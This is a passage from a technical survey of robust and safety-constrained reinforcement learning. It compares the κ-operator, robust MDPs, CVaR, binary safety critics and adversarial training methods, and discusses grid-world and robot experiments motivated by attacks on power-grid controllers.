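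The two operators differ when the damage is part of the reward for a move. In the cliff task, stepping off the cliff gives a reward of −100 and returns the learner to the start, an ordinary cell worth −13. For the edge cell five moves from the goal, the best neighbour is worth −4 and the worst is the start, so with R = 0.1 the cell is worth −1 + 0.9 × (−4) + 0.1 × (−13) = −5.9. The κ-operator gave −15.8. The R update allows for a change in where the learner lands but not in the reward for the move, so it counts the return to the start but leaves out the −100.

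In Hwang and Hong's cliff example, the cliff is a state with a high penalty, which avoids the problem. If a learner that falls first passes through a cliff state worth −112, the edge cell is worth −15.8 again. For a power grid, this means attaching the penalty for a blackout to the blacked-out state instead of the switching action that caused it.

Their tabular algorithm, ARQ-Learning, records every state that has followed s in training and takes the minimum over that record. They prove that all Q-values are within ε of the solution, with high probability, after a number of steps of the order

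1 / (μ (1 − γ)⁵ ε²) + t / (μ (1 − γ)),

up to logarithmic factors. The number μ is the share of training spent on the least-visited pair of state and action, and t measures how quickly the process forgets its starting point. Ordinary Q-learning has a bound of the same order. The proof assumes that the record for each state contains its worst neighbour. So the learner must still experience a fall at each exposed place, or at least simulate one, as with the κ-operator.

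For large state spaces, Hwang and Hong replace the record with a second learner, a "pessimistic agent" trained to maximise cost. At every step, this agent takes its own action from the main learner's current state, and the method uses the state it reaches in place of the worst neighbour. This requires a simulator that can try two actions from the same state.

The pessimistic agent also plans as if it will stay in control forever, but the update needs the neighbour that is worst for a learner who regains control. Suppose one neighbour is worth −50 regardless of who is in control, and another is worth −20 to a competent controller but −500 under permanent sabotage. The pessimistic agent moves to the second, so the update uses −20 instead of −50. Hwang and Hong expect the agent to find the right neighbour with high probability, but whether it does depends on the task.

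### Robust learning for systems that never stop

A power grid runs without a final step, and discounting suits it poorly. With γ = 0.99 and a decision every five minutes, a blackout eight hours ahead counts for only about 38% of its cost. An alternative is to maximise the average reward per step over an unlimited time. If J is this long-run average in the worst case, the robust equation becomes:

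Q(s, a) = r(s, a) − J + min_{p ∈ 𝒫(s, a)} Σₛ′ p(s′) V(s′)

Subtracting J keeps the values finite. But the operator is no longer a contraction in the usual sense, because adding 1 to every entry of a table adds 1 to every entry of the result. For the same reason, the equation determines the Q-values only up to a constant.

Xu, Ganesh and Aggarwal (2025), in *Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the operator contracts under a measure of distance that ignores a constant added to every value. Their Q-learning algorithm therefore subtracts the value of one fixed state and action from the whole table after each round. It needs on the order of 1/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors, to get within ε of the solution, so halving the error takes about four times the data. A second algorithm, which adjusts a policy directly, needs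 on the order of 1/ε³. The results cover contamination sets, total-variation balls and sets based on Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to be moved between states. Earlier work on Q-learning for this problem had shown convergence in the limit, but without a rate.

Contamination from anywhere has the same defect here. The terms −J and R minₓ V(x) are constant across states and actions, so the problem reduces to an ordinary one with discount factor 1 − R. With R = 0.01, the discount factor is 0.99, although the criterion was meant to avoid discounting.

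The theorem also assumes that under every policy and every model in the set, the system can reach any state from any other and does not cycle with a fixed period. For a grid, this assumption fails if some damage is irreparable, or even if one possible policy never restarts a tripped line. The algorithm updates every state and action in each round, which again requires a simulator.

### The mean of the worst outcomes

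Robust models guard against wrong probabilities, but their values are still averages. The κ-operator's values are averages too, so it accepts the shortcut described earlier, which saves 2 units but loses 1,000 once in a thousand trips. Avoiding such gambles requires summarizing the outcomes by something other than their average.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean outcome over the worst fraction α of cases. With α = 0.01, the worst 1% of shortcut trips consists of the 0.1% that lose 1,000 and another 0.9% that lose nothing, so the CVaR is −100. The detour always loses 2, so a learner using CVaR takes the detour for any α below 0.5.

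The general definition, for a random return X, is:

CVaR_α(X) = max_z ( z − (1/α) E[max(z − X, 0)] )

Petrik warns against the common simplification of averaging all outcomes at or below the α-quantile. In the example, the 1% quantile is 0 because 99.9% of trips lose nothing. Every trip is at or below 0, so this method returns the plain mean of −1 and selects the shortcut after all.

A learner that works one step at a time has a further difficulty. The average of a total can be built up from averages at later steps, which is what makes the Bellman equation possible. CVaR lacks this property. How much risk is acceptable now depends on how the run has gone so far, and the state does not record that. One way out is to apply CVaR at every step:

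V(s) = maxₐ [r(s, a) + γ CVaR_α(V(s′))]

This nested version is a contraction when γ is below one, but its values are hard to interpret. Suppose each of ten steps has an independent 10% chance of a mishap. With α = 0.1, the update computes the value as if a mishap happened at all ten, which has a probability of one in ten billion. Petrik points out that nested CVaR can assign different values to two policies with the same distribution of returns. On all five of his test problems, policies from nested CVaR scored worse than policies that ignored risk.

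The entropic risk measure, −(1/β) log E[exp(−βX)], can be calculated step by step. It is close to the ordinary average when β is near zero and approaches the worst case as β grows. In the shortcut example, a learner using it switches to the detour at β ≈ 0.00126. But β depends on the unit of reward, so the same learner would need a β of 1.26 if the designer counted losses in thousands. With discounting, β also has to be multiplied by γ at each step, which makes the policy less cautious about later events.

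Achab and Neu (2021), in *Robustness and risk management via distributional dynamic programming*, keep two numbers for each state and action. Q₁ represents the mean of the worst outcomes, with total probability α, and Q₂ the mean of the rest. Their weighted average αQ₁ + (1 − α)Q₂ is the ordinary Q-value. The "safe" operator updates Q₁ in three steps:

1. For each possible next state s′, it forms a bad case worth r + γ maxₐ′ Q₁(s′, a′), with probability αP(s′ | s, a), and a good case worth r + γ minₐ′ Q₂(s′, a′), with probability (1 − α)P(s′ | s, a).
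2. It sorts all the cases by value.
3. It takes the mean of the worst ones, up to a total probability of α, as the new Q₁.

The operator takes the minimum over Q₂ because it applies only where all policies have the same expected return, so a higher Q₁ always means a lower Q₂. Achab and Neu prove that under this condition the operator is a contraction and finds the highest Q₁ that any policy can achieve.

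In other tasks, an ordinary learner must first remove every action that is not optimal on average, so the safe operator only breaks ties and never gives up expected reward for safety. If attacks in N and W had a probability of exactly 2/87, the states would tie at −12.07 and the operator would choose W. At any lower probability, the ordinary learner would already have removed W. Achab and Neu also show that Q₁ is never below the true CVaR of the return, so it can overstate a policy's safety.

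In the original example of N and W, each action leads to one next state with certainty, so the mean of the worst 5% of outcomes is just that single outcome. More generally, CVaR can raise the probability of a bad outcome by a factor of up to 1/α, but it can't give weight to an outcome with probability zero.

| Operator | V(N) | V(W) | Preferred state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | −10 | −12 | N |
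| Q(κ), κ = 0.05 | −14.5 | −12.15 | W |
| Contamination from anywhere, R = 0.05 | −14.5 | −16.4 | N |
| Contamination from neighbours, R = 0.05 | −14.5 | −12.15 | W |
| Nested CVaR, α = 0.05 | −10 | −12 | N |

A designer could combine the two ideas by taking the CVaR over who is in control. If the attacker takes over with a probability κ below α, the attacked outcome gets a weight of κ/α in the mean. In a deterministic task with one attacker, nested CVaR is therefore equivalent to the κ-operator with the larger value κ/α in place of κ. With κ = 0.01 and α = 0.05, N is worth −28 and W is worth −12.6, so the learner chooses W, whereas plain Q(0.01) chose N.

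### Whether failure can still be avoided

Some safety requirements have no price. For these, a learner can estimate a safety value, often called a safety critic, alongside the ordinary Q-value. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, use the simplest kind. Their b(s, a) is 1 if taking action a in state s makes failure unavoidable, and 0 if the learner can still avoid it forever. With i(s) = 1 in failure states and 0 elsewhere, the update is:

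b(s, a) = i(s) + (1 − i(s)) minₐ′ b(s′, a′)

An action is unsafe if the system has already failed or if every action in the next state s′ is unsafe. The environment has to be deterministic, so that s′ is a single state.

This operator is not a contraction, and its equation can have several solutions. For example, if the controller can wait in a state indefinitely without harm, the equation for waiting there is b = b, which both 0 and 1 satisfy. Marking every action in every state as unsafe is also always a solution, but a useless one.

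Castellano and colleagues prove that, under every other solution, the learner can avoid failure forever from any state marked as safe by taking only actions marked 0. No state marked as unsafe can reach a state marked as safe. If it could, the equation would require it to be marked as safe too. A solution can still mark safe states as unsafe. If a grid had two safe operating modes and no way to switch between them, one valid solution would mark both as safe and another would mark only one.

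With a finite table and a known model, one can find the full safe region simply by starting with every action marked as safe. Each sweep then marks as unsafe the actions that make failure unavoidable within one more step. The starting point cannot be controlled this way in a neural network trained on samples, so Castellano and colleagues supply examples of states known to be safe and retrain the network until its labels agree with the equation on all collected data. They found that the safe examples help keep the network from marking everything as unsafe.

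Most other safety critics get a unique solution by adding a discount factor, which makes their values less accurate. With γ = 0.99, an unavoidable failure 100 steps ahead has a value of 0.37 instead of 1, and one 500 steps ahead has a value below 0.01. The designer then has to choose a threshold, and any threshold above zero misses some states from which failure is unavoidable.

The binary operator assumes the learner stays in control, which is its main weakness for networks under attack. In a cell at the edge of the cliff, b marks stepping down as unsafe but the cell itself as safe, because the learner can avoid the fall by moving right. A learner that maximises reward within these limits walks along the edge, just as Q-learning does.

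### A single value for reward and safety

Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from October 2026, include an opponent and combine the two kinds of value. At each step, the opponent sees the learner's action a and adds a disturbance d, such as a push on a robot. A safety margin g(s) gives the distance to failure and is negative once the system has failed. The method learns a safety value S for the current policy:

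S(s, a, d) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min{ g(s), E[S(s′, a′, d′)] }

Here a′ and d′ are the choices that the learner and the opponent would currently make in the next state. The inner minimum makes S reflect the smallest margin on the way, so a comfortable margin later can't make up for a failure now. The joint value Q then uses S as a ceiling:

Q(s, a, d) = (1 − γ) min{ r, g(s) } + γ min{ r + E[maxₐ′ min_d′ Q(s′, a′, d′)], S(s, a, d) }

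Suppose γ = 0.9, the reward is 1, which is below the margin, and the expected joint value of the next state is 50. If S is 80, the ceiling has no effect and Q is 0.1 + 0.9 × 51 = 46, the same as in an ordinary update. If S is −5, Q is 0.1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4.4, and a higher value for the next state would not raise it. With a fixed penalty for failure, a large enough reward can outweigh the danger.

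Each formula is a contraction if the other value stays fixed, but the two together may not be. A tiny change in Q can change which action the learner selects, and S then jumps to the safety value of a different policy. Rao and colleagues therefore update S much faster than Q, so that S nearly settles before Q changes. For finite tables, they prove that learning converges to the highest return any policy can guarantee while staying safe, whatever the disturbances.

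The theorem makes the demanding assumptions that learning ends up close to a set of Q-values whose policy is already safe, and that the safety value near that set is clearly negative for dangerous actions. Under these assumptions, the proof shows that the policy stays safe and becomes optimal, but it does not show that learning from an arbitrary start gets close to that set.

The designer also has to multiply the safety margins by a constant large enough that the ceiling does not interfere in safe states. A constant of (2 − γ) r_max / ((1 − γ) δ) is sufficient, where r_max is the largest possible reward and δ is the smallest unscaled safety value that a safe policy reaches in the safe region. With γ = 0.99, r_max = 1 and δ = 0.1, this constant is 1,010, and it grows without limit as δ approaches zero. Rao and colleagues warn that such large constants can make training unstable, and in practice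 they set the constant by trial.

Rao and colleagues tested a neural-network version of the unified method on 11 simulated movement tasks with an active opponent, with 1,500 test runs per task. Its average safety cost was at most 0.03 on every task. On all but one task, it earned more reward than a safety filter, which overrides the unsafe actions of a separately trained policy. Methods that only limit the average cost sometimes earned more reward but were less safe. On one walking task, such a method earned 3,963 at an average cost of 0.25, while the unified method earned 2,870 at a cost of zero. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the strict guarantee no longer holds once neural networks replace the tables. The method also requires a well-defined safety margin and full knowledge of the current state.

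The opponent in this model acts at every step, and the formulas don't include the probability of an attack. The model suits disturbances that are always present but limited in strength, such as wind or small swings in demand. If the disturbance could replace the learner's action, every state one hostile action away from failure would count as unsafe, however unlikely a takeover was. On a power grid where some available switching action could always cause a blackout, no state would count as safe. The κ-operator can still rank such states because it weights the damage by the probability of a takeover.

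## Experiments in grid worlds

Researchers first tested the κ-operator on small grids, where they could inject attacks at a chosen rate. In most tests, κ-methods earned more reward under attack than standard learners. The size of the advantage depended on how many routes the grid offered and how cautious exploration had already made the standard learners.

### The puddle worlds of 2018

Klima and colleagues ran three sets of experiments, with these settings in the main tests:

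| | First 2018 paper | Second 2018 paper | 2019 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 10 × 10 puddle world | 6 × 6 puddle world | cliff walking and 6 × 6 puddle world |
| Penalty for a fall | −1,000 | −1,000 | −100 |
| Training episodes, no attacks | 50,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| Test episodes, with attacks | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Attack probability per step | 0.001 to 0.9 | 0.001 to 0.2 | 0.001 to 0.2 |

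Each ordinary move gave a reward of −1, and an attacker made the move with the lowest Q-value. The baselines were Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA. Every learner explored with ε = 0.1 during training. The κ-methods were given the attack probability in advance and used it as κ.

In a puddle world, two agents jointly control movement from the top left corner to the bottom right. In the first paper, one agent could stay or move right and the other could stay or move down, so if both moved, the result was a diagonal step. An attack reversed one agent's choice, for example turning a diagonal step into a step right or down.

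Klima and colleagues found that Q(κ) learned a path of length 10 at κ = 0, 13 at κ = 0.01, 15 at κ = 0.1 and 16 at κ = 0.3. (The lengths probably include the starting cell, since nine diagonal moves cross the grid.) The longer paths kept away from puddles that lay ahead, but still passed close to puddles the agents had already gone past. No attacker could push the agents back into these puddles, because neither agent could move left or up. Over the whole range of attack probabilities, Q(κ) earned the most reward, and Expected SARSA(κ) also beat all three baselines.

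In the second paper, the agents could also move up, left or two cells to the right, which gave them more routes. The path length stayed at 6 for κ = 0, 0.001 and 0.01, although the route could change, and rose to 8 at κ = 0.1. Klima and colleagues report that Q(κ) found a path as short as Q-learning's but safer, and earned much more under attack. Q-learning values two equally short routes the same, whereas any κ above zero favours the safer one. Q(κ) gains this part of its advantage without losing reward or requiring an accurate κ.

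Expected SARSA(κ) did at least as well as Expected SARSA and much better than SARSA, but SARSA was a weak baseline. Without communication between the agents, it often failed to reach the goal, and even the best quarter of its runs performed much worse than the κ-methods. Its temporal-difference errors had not settled after 300,000 episodes, which Klima and colleagues attribute mainly to constant exploration and the high variance of its targets. Expected SARSA is a more informative baseline because it is less noisy.

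### More reward and more falls

In the first paper, Q(κ) stepped into puddles more often than some of the baselines at an attack probability of 0.001, but earned more reward. Klima and colleagues take this as a sign that it avoids unnecessary detours when attacks are very rare.

Cliff walking shows how both can be true. Suppose an attacker takes over on one step in a thousand. The route along the edge has ten exposed cells, plus the starting cell, which is right next to the cliff. On the route one row up, only the starting cell is exposed, apart from a tiny chance of two attacks in a row.

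| Route | Moves without attacks | Falls per 1,000 crossings | Average cost per crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the edge | 13 | about 11 | about 14.2 |
| One row up | 15 | about 1 | about 15.1 |

A learner that maximises expected return takes the edge route, even though it falls eleven times as often there as on the other route. The edge route saves two moves per crossing, and the penalty from its ten additional falls per thousand crossings is equivalent to about one move per crossing. If the penalty for a fall were above roughly 200 instead of 100, the other route would have the higher expected return.

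With the penalty of 1,000 in the 2018 papers, an extra move is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a fall by at least 0.1 percentage points per episode. Expected SARSA, trained with ε = 0.1, estimates this risk as if random slips happened on a tenth of all steps. When attacks are a hundred times rarer, it therefore makes extra moves for protection it rarely needs.

A higher average reward doesn't mean fewer disasters. Someone who runs a power grid would want to know both the average reward and how often disasters happen. The 2018 papers report the rate of falls alongside the reward, but the 2019 experiments report only the average return.

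### Early and converged performance in 2019

In their 2019 paper, Klima and colleagues first measured the learners' return during training. Early performance was the average return over the first 100 episodes, repeated 300 times. Converged performance was the average over 100,000 episodes, repeated ten times. They tested a range of learning rates in three versions of each grid: one without disturbances, one with a random action on 10% of steps, and one with an attack on 10% of steps. They set κ to 0.1 throughout.

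The κ-methods had the best early performance, and their advantage was largest under attack. After convergence, they beat Q-learning and SARSA but did only "at least as well" as Expected SARSA, the strongest baseline. Their main benefit over Expected SARSA was therefore faster learning.

Some of Q(κ)'s advantage over Q-learning came from avoiding falls caused by exploration rather than attacks. The learners explored on 10% of steps while the researchers measured their returns, so Q-learning kept falling off the cliff through its own exploratory moves. Q(κ) stays further from the edge because it plans for attacks, and that distance also protects it from exploratory falls.

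The early results seem to conflict with the first 2018 paper, in which Klima and colleagues trained each method for only 1,000 to 10,000 episodes and then tested it under attack. In that paper, Q(κ) and Q-learning converged more slowly than the on-policy methods, including Expected SARSA(κ). The conflict may arise because the first 2018 paper tested the finished policies, while the 2019 paper counted the reward earned during learning. The 2018 test also used a larger grid and a penalty ten times as large, which may have contributed. A designer who can train for only a few thousand episodes might still do better with Expected SARSA(κ) than with Q(κ).

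In the 2019 paper's second set of tests, every method trained without attacks and faced them only afterwards. In the puddle world, both κ-methods beat the baselines, and Q(κ) was best at every attack probability from 0.001 to 0.2. On cliff walking, the κ-methods did about as well as Expected SARSA or SARSA over parts of that range.

Klima and colleagues attribute the near-ties to the small number of safe, short paths past the cliff. A rough calculation suggests that, of the three sensible routes, Q(κ) chooses the middle one, a row up from the edge, for any κ between about 0.002 and 0.04. Expected SARSA with ε = 0.1 also chooses it, so the two learners should behave almost identically in this range. At higher attack rates the top row becomes better, because two attacks in a row are enough to push a learner from the middle route off the cliff.

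Klima (2019), in *Multi-Agent Learning for Security and Sustainability*, plots the same results on axes that run from a penalty of about 14 to about 90 per episode on the cliff, and from about 5 to about 20 in the puddle world. The κ-methods thus had their clearest win in the puddle world, where less was at stake. Penalties there differed by only about 15 moves between the mildest and harshest conditions.

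### How wrong κ can be

In practice, nobody knows the attack probability exactly. All three papers therefore include tests in which κ stayed fixed while the true probability varied.

| Task | Fixed κ | True probabilities tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 puddle world | 0.01 | 0.001 to 0.2 | Q(κ) best up to 0.05 |
| 10 × 10 puddle world | 0.1 | 0.001 to 0.2 | Q(κ) best at 0.1 and 0.2 |
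| 6 × 6, communication | 0.01 | 0.001 to 0.2 | Q(κ) best up to 0.05 |
| 6 × 6, communication | 0.1 | 0.001 to 0.2 | Q(κ) best from 0.1 upwards |
| 6 × 6, no communication | 0.1 | 0.001 to 0.2 | Expected SARSA(κ) beats all baselines |
| Cliff walking, 2019 | 0.1 | 0.025 to 0.2 | κ-methods about level with SARSA |
| 6 × 6 puddle world, 2019 | 0.1 | 0.025 to 0.2 | both κ-methods beat all baselines |

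In the 2018 tests with communication, a κ of 0.01 kept its advantage when attacks were five times as frequent as assumed, but lost it at ten times. A κ of 0.1 already lost its advantage when attacks were half as frequent as assumed. In the 2019 puddle world, by contrast, a κ of 0.1 still beat the baselines when the true probability was only a quarter of the assumed value.

In the larger puddle world, the path for κ = 0.1 was five steps longer than the shortest one. If attacks are rarer than assumed, a learner on this path therefore loses at most about five units of reward per episode compared with the best policy. If attacks are more frequent than assumed, the loss can be much larger, because a single fall reduces the reward by 1,000. A designer unsure between two values of κ would usually lose less reward by choosing the higher one, as long as detours are as short as they are here.

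These tests varied only the rate of attack. The attacker still took over one agent at a time and made the move with the lowest Q-value, as in the attack model behind the κ-methods. For a real network, even the estimated rate may be wrong by much more than a factor of five, since an operator may have no record of any comparable attack.

### A faster method in 2023

Liu and colleagues tested their algorithm, which keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic table, on cliff walking and on an inverted pendulum. In the pendulum task, a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright, earning a reward of 1 for each step the pole stays up. They limited episodes to 100 steps and trained with κ = 0.2.

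They then disturbed the finished policy at several rates, not just the one used in training. One kind of disturbance replaced the learner's action with a random one. The other applied a fixed action, a step down in the grid or a 0.5-newton push to the left on the cart. Averaged over 100 test runs, the robust algorithm earned much more reward overall than ORLC, a non-robust algorithm. Because the two share most of their structure, this comparison isolates the effect of planning for attacks better than a comparison of unrelated methods would.

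The test attackers differed from the one in training, but they were also weaker. A constant push to the left does harm only when the pole needs a push to the right, and at other times it helps. A hundred runs are too few to measure rare failures. A policy that fails in 1% of runs on average would have a 37% chance of showing no failures in a hundred runs.

Liu and colleagues also compared their 2023 algorithm with Q(κ), the 2019 method of Klima and colleagues. Q(κ) converged more slowly in both tasks because it changes one table entry after each step, whereas the 2023 algorithm estimates the transition probabilities and, after each episode, recalculates the values of all the state-action pairs it has tried.

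This needs fewer episodes but more computation. On one processor core, 100 episodes of cliff walking took about five seconds, so the 100,000 training episodes in the 2019 paper would take about 83 minutes.

### The attacker that the learner expected

In the main tests of 2018 and 2019, the attacker followed the same rule, at the same rate, as the attacker assumed in the update. For a single learner with a fully converged table, theory already guarantees that Q(κ) achieves the highest average return against the worst attacker of this kind, so a good result in such a test mostly confirms that training lasted long enough. The experiments are more informative about questions the theory leaves open, such as how fast the method learns, how much a wrong κ hurts performance, and how large the gap to other methods is.

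The definition in the 2019 paper suggests that the attacker reads each learner's own table. If it does, another problem is that a badly trained learner could appear safer than it is. If a learner has never fallen from some exposed cell, its table shows no danger there, and an attacker relying on that table has no reason to push it off.

Nisioti, Bloembergen and Kaisers (2021) addressed part of this problem in *Robust multi-agent Q-learning in cooperative games with adversaries*. Their algorithm, RoM-Q, prepares a team for adversaries who choose both which agents to attack and what those agents then do. Nisioti and colleagues trained policies with RoM-Q, Q-learning and minimax-Q, and derived an attack from each. They then tested every policy against all of the attacks, which is fairer than testing it only against the attack derived from its own Q-table. RoM-Q earned the most reward in every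 case.

But an attack that a policy has not seen before can still be weak. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) reports that several robust methods, including RoM-Q, did well against the adversaries they had met in training but failed against worst-case adversaries at test time. The paper suggests that RoM-Q's approximation of the worst case during training was too weak. This explanation is a hypothesis from researchers who were proposing a competing method, but the failure shows why testing a policy against the attacker used in training can overstate its robustness.

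The grid worlds also leave out the dangers that motivated the κ-operator. Attacks last one step, strike one agent at a time and are equally likely in every state and at every step, a simplification that Klima acknowledges in his thesis. A fall ends the episode or sends the agents back to the start, but it does not damage the grid, make the next attack more likely or put a load on anything else. Puddles stay in place, whereas a cascade in a power grid changes which states are dangerous. The results therefore support the κ-operator as a way of avoiding hazards at known places, but do not show whether it can contain failures that spread.

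### Giving the baselines the same information

The κ-methods were given the attacker's rule and rate before training, but in the tests with attack-free training the baselines were given neither. Training an ordinary Q-learner under simulated attacks can remove this difference.

Suppose the simulator replaces the learner's action with the worst one on a share κ of steps, and the learner credits the outcome to the action it had intended. Let U(s, a) be the value of actually carrying out action a in state s. The value of intending a is then:

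Q(s, a) = (1 − κ) U(s, a) + κ min_b U(s, b)

The last term is the same for every intended action, so it does not affect which one is best. The value of the best intention is (1 − κ) max U + κ min U, the same mixture that Q(κ) uses. In the cliff-edge cell discussed earlier, intending to move right is worth 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × (−113) = −15.8, the value that Q(κ) computed without an attack. With enough training, an ordinary Q-learner should therefore find the same policy.

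The 2019 results with attacks during training also support the calculation, since Expected SARSA performed nearly as well as the κ-methods once it had converged. Q-learning still performed worse, but this does not contradict the calculation. Falls during exploration were still reducing its reward, and if it credited outcomes to the action carried out instead of the intended one, the attacks would not have changed its values.

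Wang, Gadot and colleagues (2023), in *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs*, provide more direct evidence for a related kind of danger. In their cliff world, a move sometimes goes in the wrong direction, with a probability that may vary within a range. Their method, EWoK, leaves the learner unchanged and makes its training environment harsher:

1. The simulator draws several possible next states for the chosen action.
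2. It picks one of them at random, favouring those with low estimated values.
3. The learner treats the result as an ordinary observation.

A temperature setting controls how strongly the second step favours bad outcomes. If nine of ten drawn states are worth −6 and the tenth is worth −113, a temperature of 50 makes the simulator pick the bad state 49% of the time instead of 10%. Ordinary Q-learning trained this way learned a policy that was close to the exact robust optimum and kept away from the cliff, while the best policy for the undisturbed simulator walked along the edge.

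EWoK, like the uncertainty sets of Ghosh and colleagues, covers only outcomes that the simulator already produces, so in a cliff world without random slips the learner would stay on the edge. To simulate a hijacked controller, someone must add the attacks, making the same assumptions about their rule and rate that the κ-operator needs.

The remaining difference is how much experience each approach needs. Over 100,000 episodes of 15 moves, a simulator with an attack probability of 0.001 produces about 1,500 attacks, or roughly 100 in each cell along the route, which is probably enough for a usable estimate. At 0.00001, the rate estimated earlier for a power grid controller, there would be only about one attack per cell. A designer could simulate attacks more often and correct for it with weights, but Q(κ) doesn't need this correction. Q(κ) should have its largest advantage when attacks are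 this rare, but none of the three papers by Klima and colleagues compares it with a baseline trained on such rare simulated attacks.

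## Experiments with neural networks and teams of agents

In a grid world with four actions, a learner can find the worst action by comparing four values in a table. A robot whose motors accept any torque within a range has infinitely many actions, and a team of agents has one joint action for every combination of individual actions. In such systems, neural networks replace the table, and the learner has to search for the most harmful action.

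### A second network as the attacker

Deep reinforcement learning with continuous actions usually trains two networks. The critic takes a state and an action and outputs a Q-value. The actor takes a state and is trained to output an action with a high Q-value. An action-robust method adds an adversary network, which is trained to output actions with low Q-values. The critic then estimates the value of a mixed policy in which the adversary acts with probability κ and the actor acts otherwise.

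Tessler and colleagues built such a version in 2019 alongside their theory. They tested it in MuJoCo, a physics simulator often used for walking and running robots, with sudden disturbances and changes in the robot's mass. Their policies were more robust and, to their surprise, also performed better without any disturbance. They interpret this as regularization, meaning the adversary keeps the network from relying on quirks of its training. Their convergence proof requires the agent to find its best policy against each adversary before the adversary changes, which a network trained in small steps does not do. They also warn that a small change in the adversary may completely change the agent's best policy.

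A later comparison was much less favourable. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, propose a successor that needs no adversary network. Their attacker adds a disturbance δ to the chosen action at every step, but can't change any component of the action by more than a limit m. For a deterministic policy π, the robust critic satisfies:

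Q_adv(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) min_{|δ| ≤ m} Q_adv(s′, π(s′) + δ)

The learner uses gradient descent to search for the critic's lowest value within m of the action the policy chooses. If the policy chooses a torque of 0.5 and m is 0.2, the search starts near 0.5 and stays between 0.3 and 0.7. It can stop at a local minimum, in which case the learner overestimates its robust value.

An ordinary critic Q learns alongside the robust critic Q_adv, and training adjusts the policy to raise ωQ + (1 − ω)Q_adv, with ω between 0.4 and 0.6. This resembles the κ-operator, except that the mixing happens outside the recursion. The robust critic assumes an attack at every future step, so 1 − ω acts as the probability that an attacker is present for the whole run. When the two critics pull the network in opposite directions, as they often do, the method removes the conflicting part of each adjustment.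 Without this correction, the hopping robot's score under one attack fell from 2,554 to 1,025.

Nie and colleagues compared their method with TD3, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, and, for each task and attack, with whichever of the two 2019 methods did better. Each cell lists the average return without attacks, followed by the return under the strongest attack tested.

| Task | TD3 | Tessler and colleagues | Nie and colleagues |
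|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,548 / 719 | 705 / 56 | 6,228 / 2,853 |
| Walker2d | 3,953 / 740 | 2,616 / 1,070 | 4,725 / 1,172 |
| Hopper | 3,155 / 621 | 2,865 / 806 | 3,618 / 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,745 / 2,941 | 1,461 / 676 | 12,088 / 3,228 |

In this comparison, the 2019 methods did worse than TD3 on every task without an attack, which contradicts the original finding. The size of the gap is uncertain because researchers proposing a rival method may tune an older one less carefully. Still, the comparison shows that the benefit Tessler and colleagues found doesn't always appear.

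The 2025 method scored highest throughout, but its two-legged walker still lost 75% of its return under the strongest attack, compared with 81% for TD3. On the same test, TD3 trained with random noise on its actions scored 1,064 and the 2025 method scored 1,172, a difference well within the reported errors. The method worked better for the hopping robot when Nie and colleagues combined it with PPO, another standard learner. That version kept 75% of its return under the strongest attack, compared with 46% for ordinary PPO.

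### When the adversary is too strong

An adversary can also win so often that the agent learns very little. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an adversary that keeps knocking a walking robot over. The robot then spends much of its training on the ground, where it gets little information about how to walk.

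Many deep methods train two critics and use the lower estimate to counter overestimation. Wu and colleagues also find that the critics' estimates diverge under attack. If one critic gives 100 and the other 60, the learner uses 60, so its values become systematically too low as the disagreement grows. To address this, they add a penalty for large disagreements between the critics.

To address the first problem, they change the adversary's reward from −r to −(r + R(s)), where R(s) measures how far the robot has moved past certain danger thresholds, such as a minimum torso height. The adversary therefore receives less reward in dangerous states. Over five training runs on a running task, weakening the attacks in dangerous states led to higher and steadier returns than ignoring the danger. Strengthening the attacks in those states made training unstable.

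In a network prone to cascades, an adversary that holds back in dangerous states would leave the agent without practice in the situation that matters most. After a grid loses a major line, the second failure is the one most likely to cause a blackout. It might be better to restrain the adversary early in training and remove the restraint once the agent can survive a first failure.

### MARTA: choosing when and which agent fails

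In a team, the adversary must also choose which agent to attack. In *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2026) present MARTA, a method that splits the attack between two learners. The Switcher observes the whole team and decides at each step whether an agent should fail, and which one. The Adversary then chooses the faulty agent's action, either at random or to do as much harm as possible. The other agents keep following their own policies and share one team reward.

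Without a penalty for faults, the Switcher would cause them constantly, and the team would become overly cautious. The Switcher therefore incurs a fixed penalty c for each fault, so it acts only where the fault would lower the team's return by more than c. In Traffic Junction, a grid world where cars must cross without colliding, the Switcher concentrated its faults at the intersections and the points where cars enter or leave.

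For small problems, Mguni and colleagues give a Q-learning rule. Leaving out an index for the Switcher's current choice, it is:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [min{ F(s), r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) } − Q(s, a)]

F(s) = c + min_{i, aᵢ} max_{a₋ᵢ} Q(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

Here a is the team's joint action, aᵢ is agent i's action, and a₋ᵢ is the other agents' actions. F(s) is the value of the worst single fault when the healthy agents respond as well as they can, plus the cost c.

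In the earlier example of two substation controllers, the state had a value of −10 in normal operation and −30 under the worst single fault. With c = 5, F is −25, which is below −10, so the Switcher causes the fault. With c = 25, F is −5, which is above −10, so the Switcher does not cause the fault.

The κ-operator subtracts a share κ of the damage that a fault would do, whereas MARTA subtracts only the damage above c. In the earlier choice between states N and W, where the worst actions lowered the value by 90 and 3 respectively, a learner using MARTA's rule would prefer W until c reached 88.

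The cost c has the same unit as the reward and doesn't depend on how often faults occur, so a designer who knows that a fault happens once a year can't enter that rate in the rule. For cases where c is hard to choose, Mguni and colleagues offer a version with a fixed budget of faults. This version adds the remaining budget to the state, so the Switcher can learn to save its faults for when they do the most damage.

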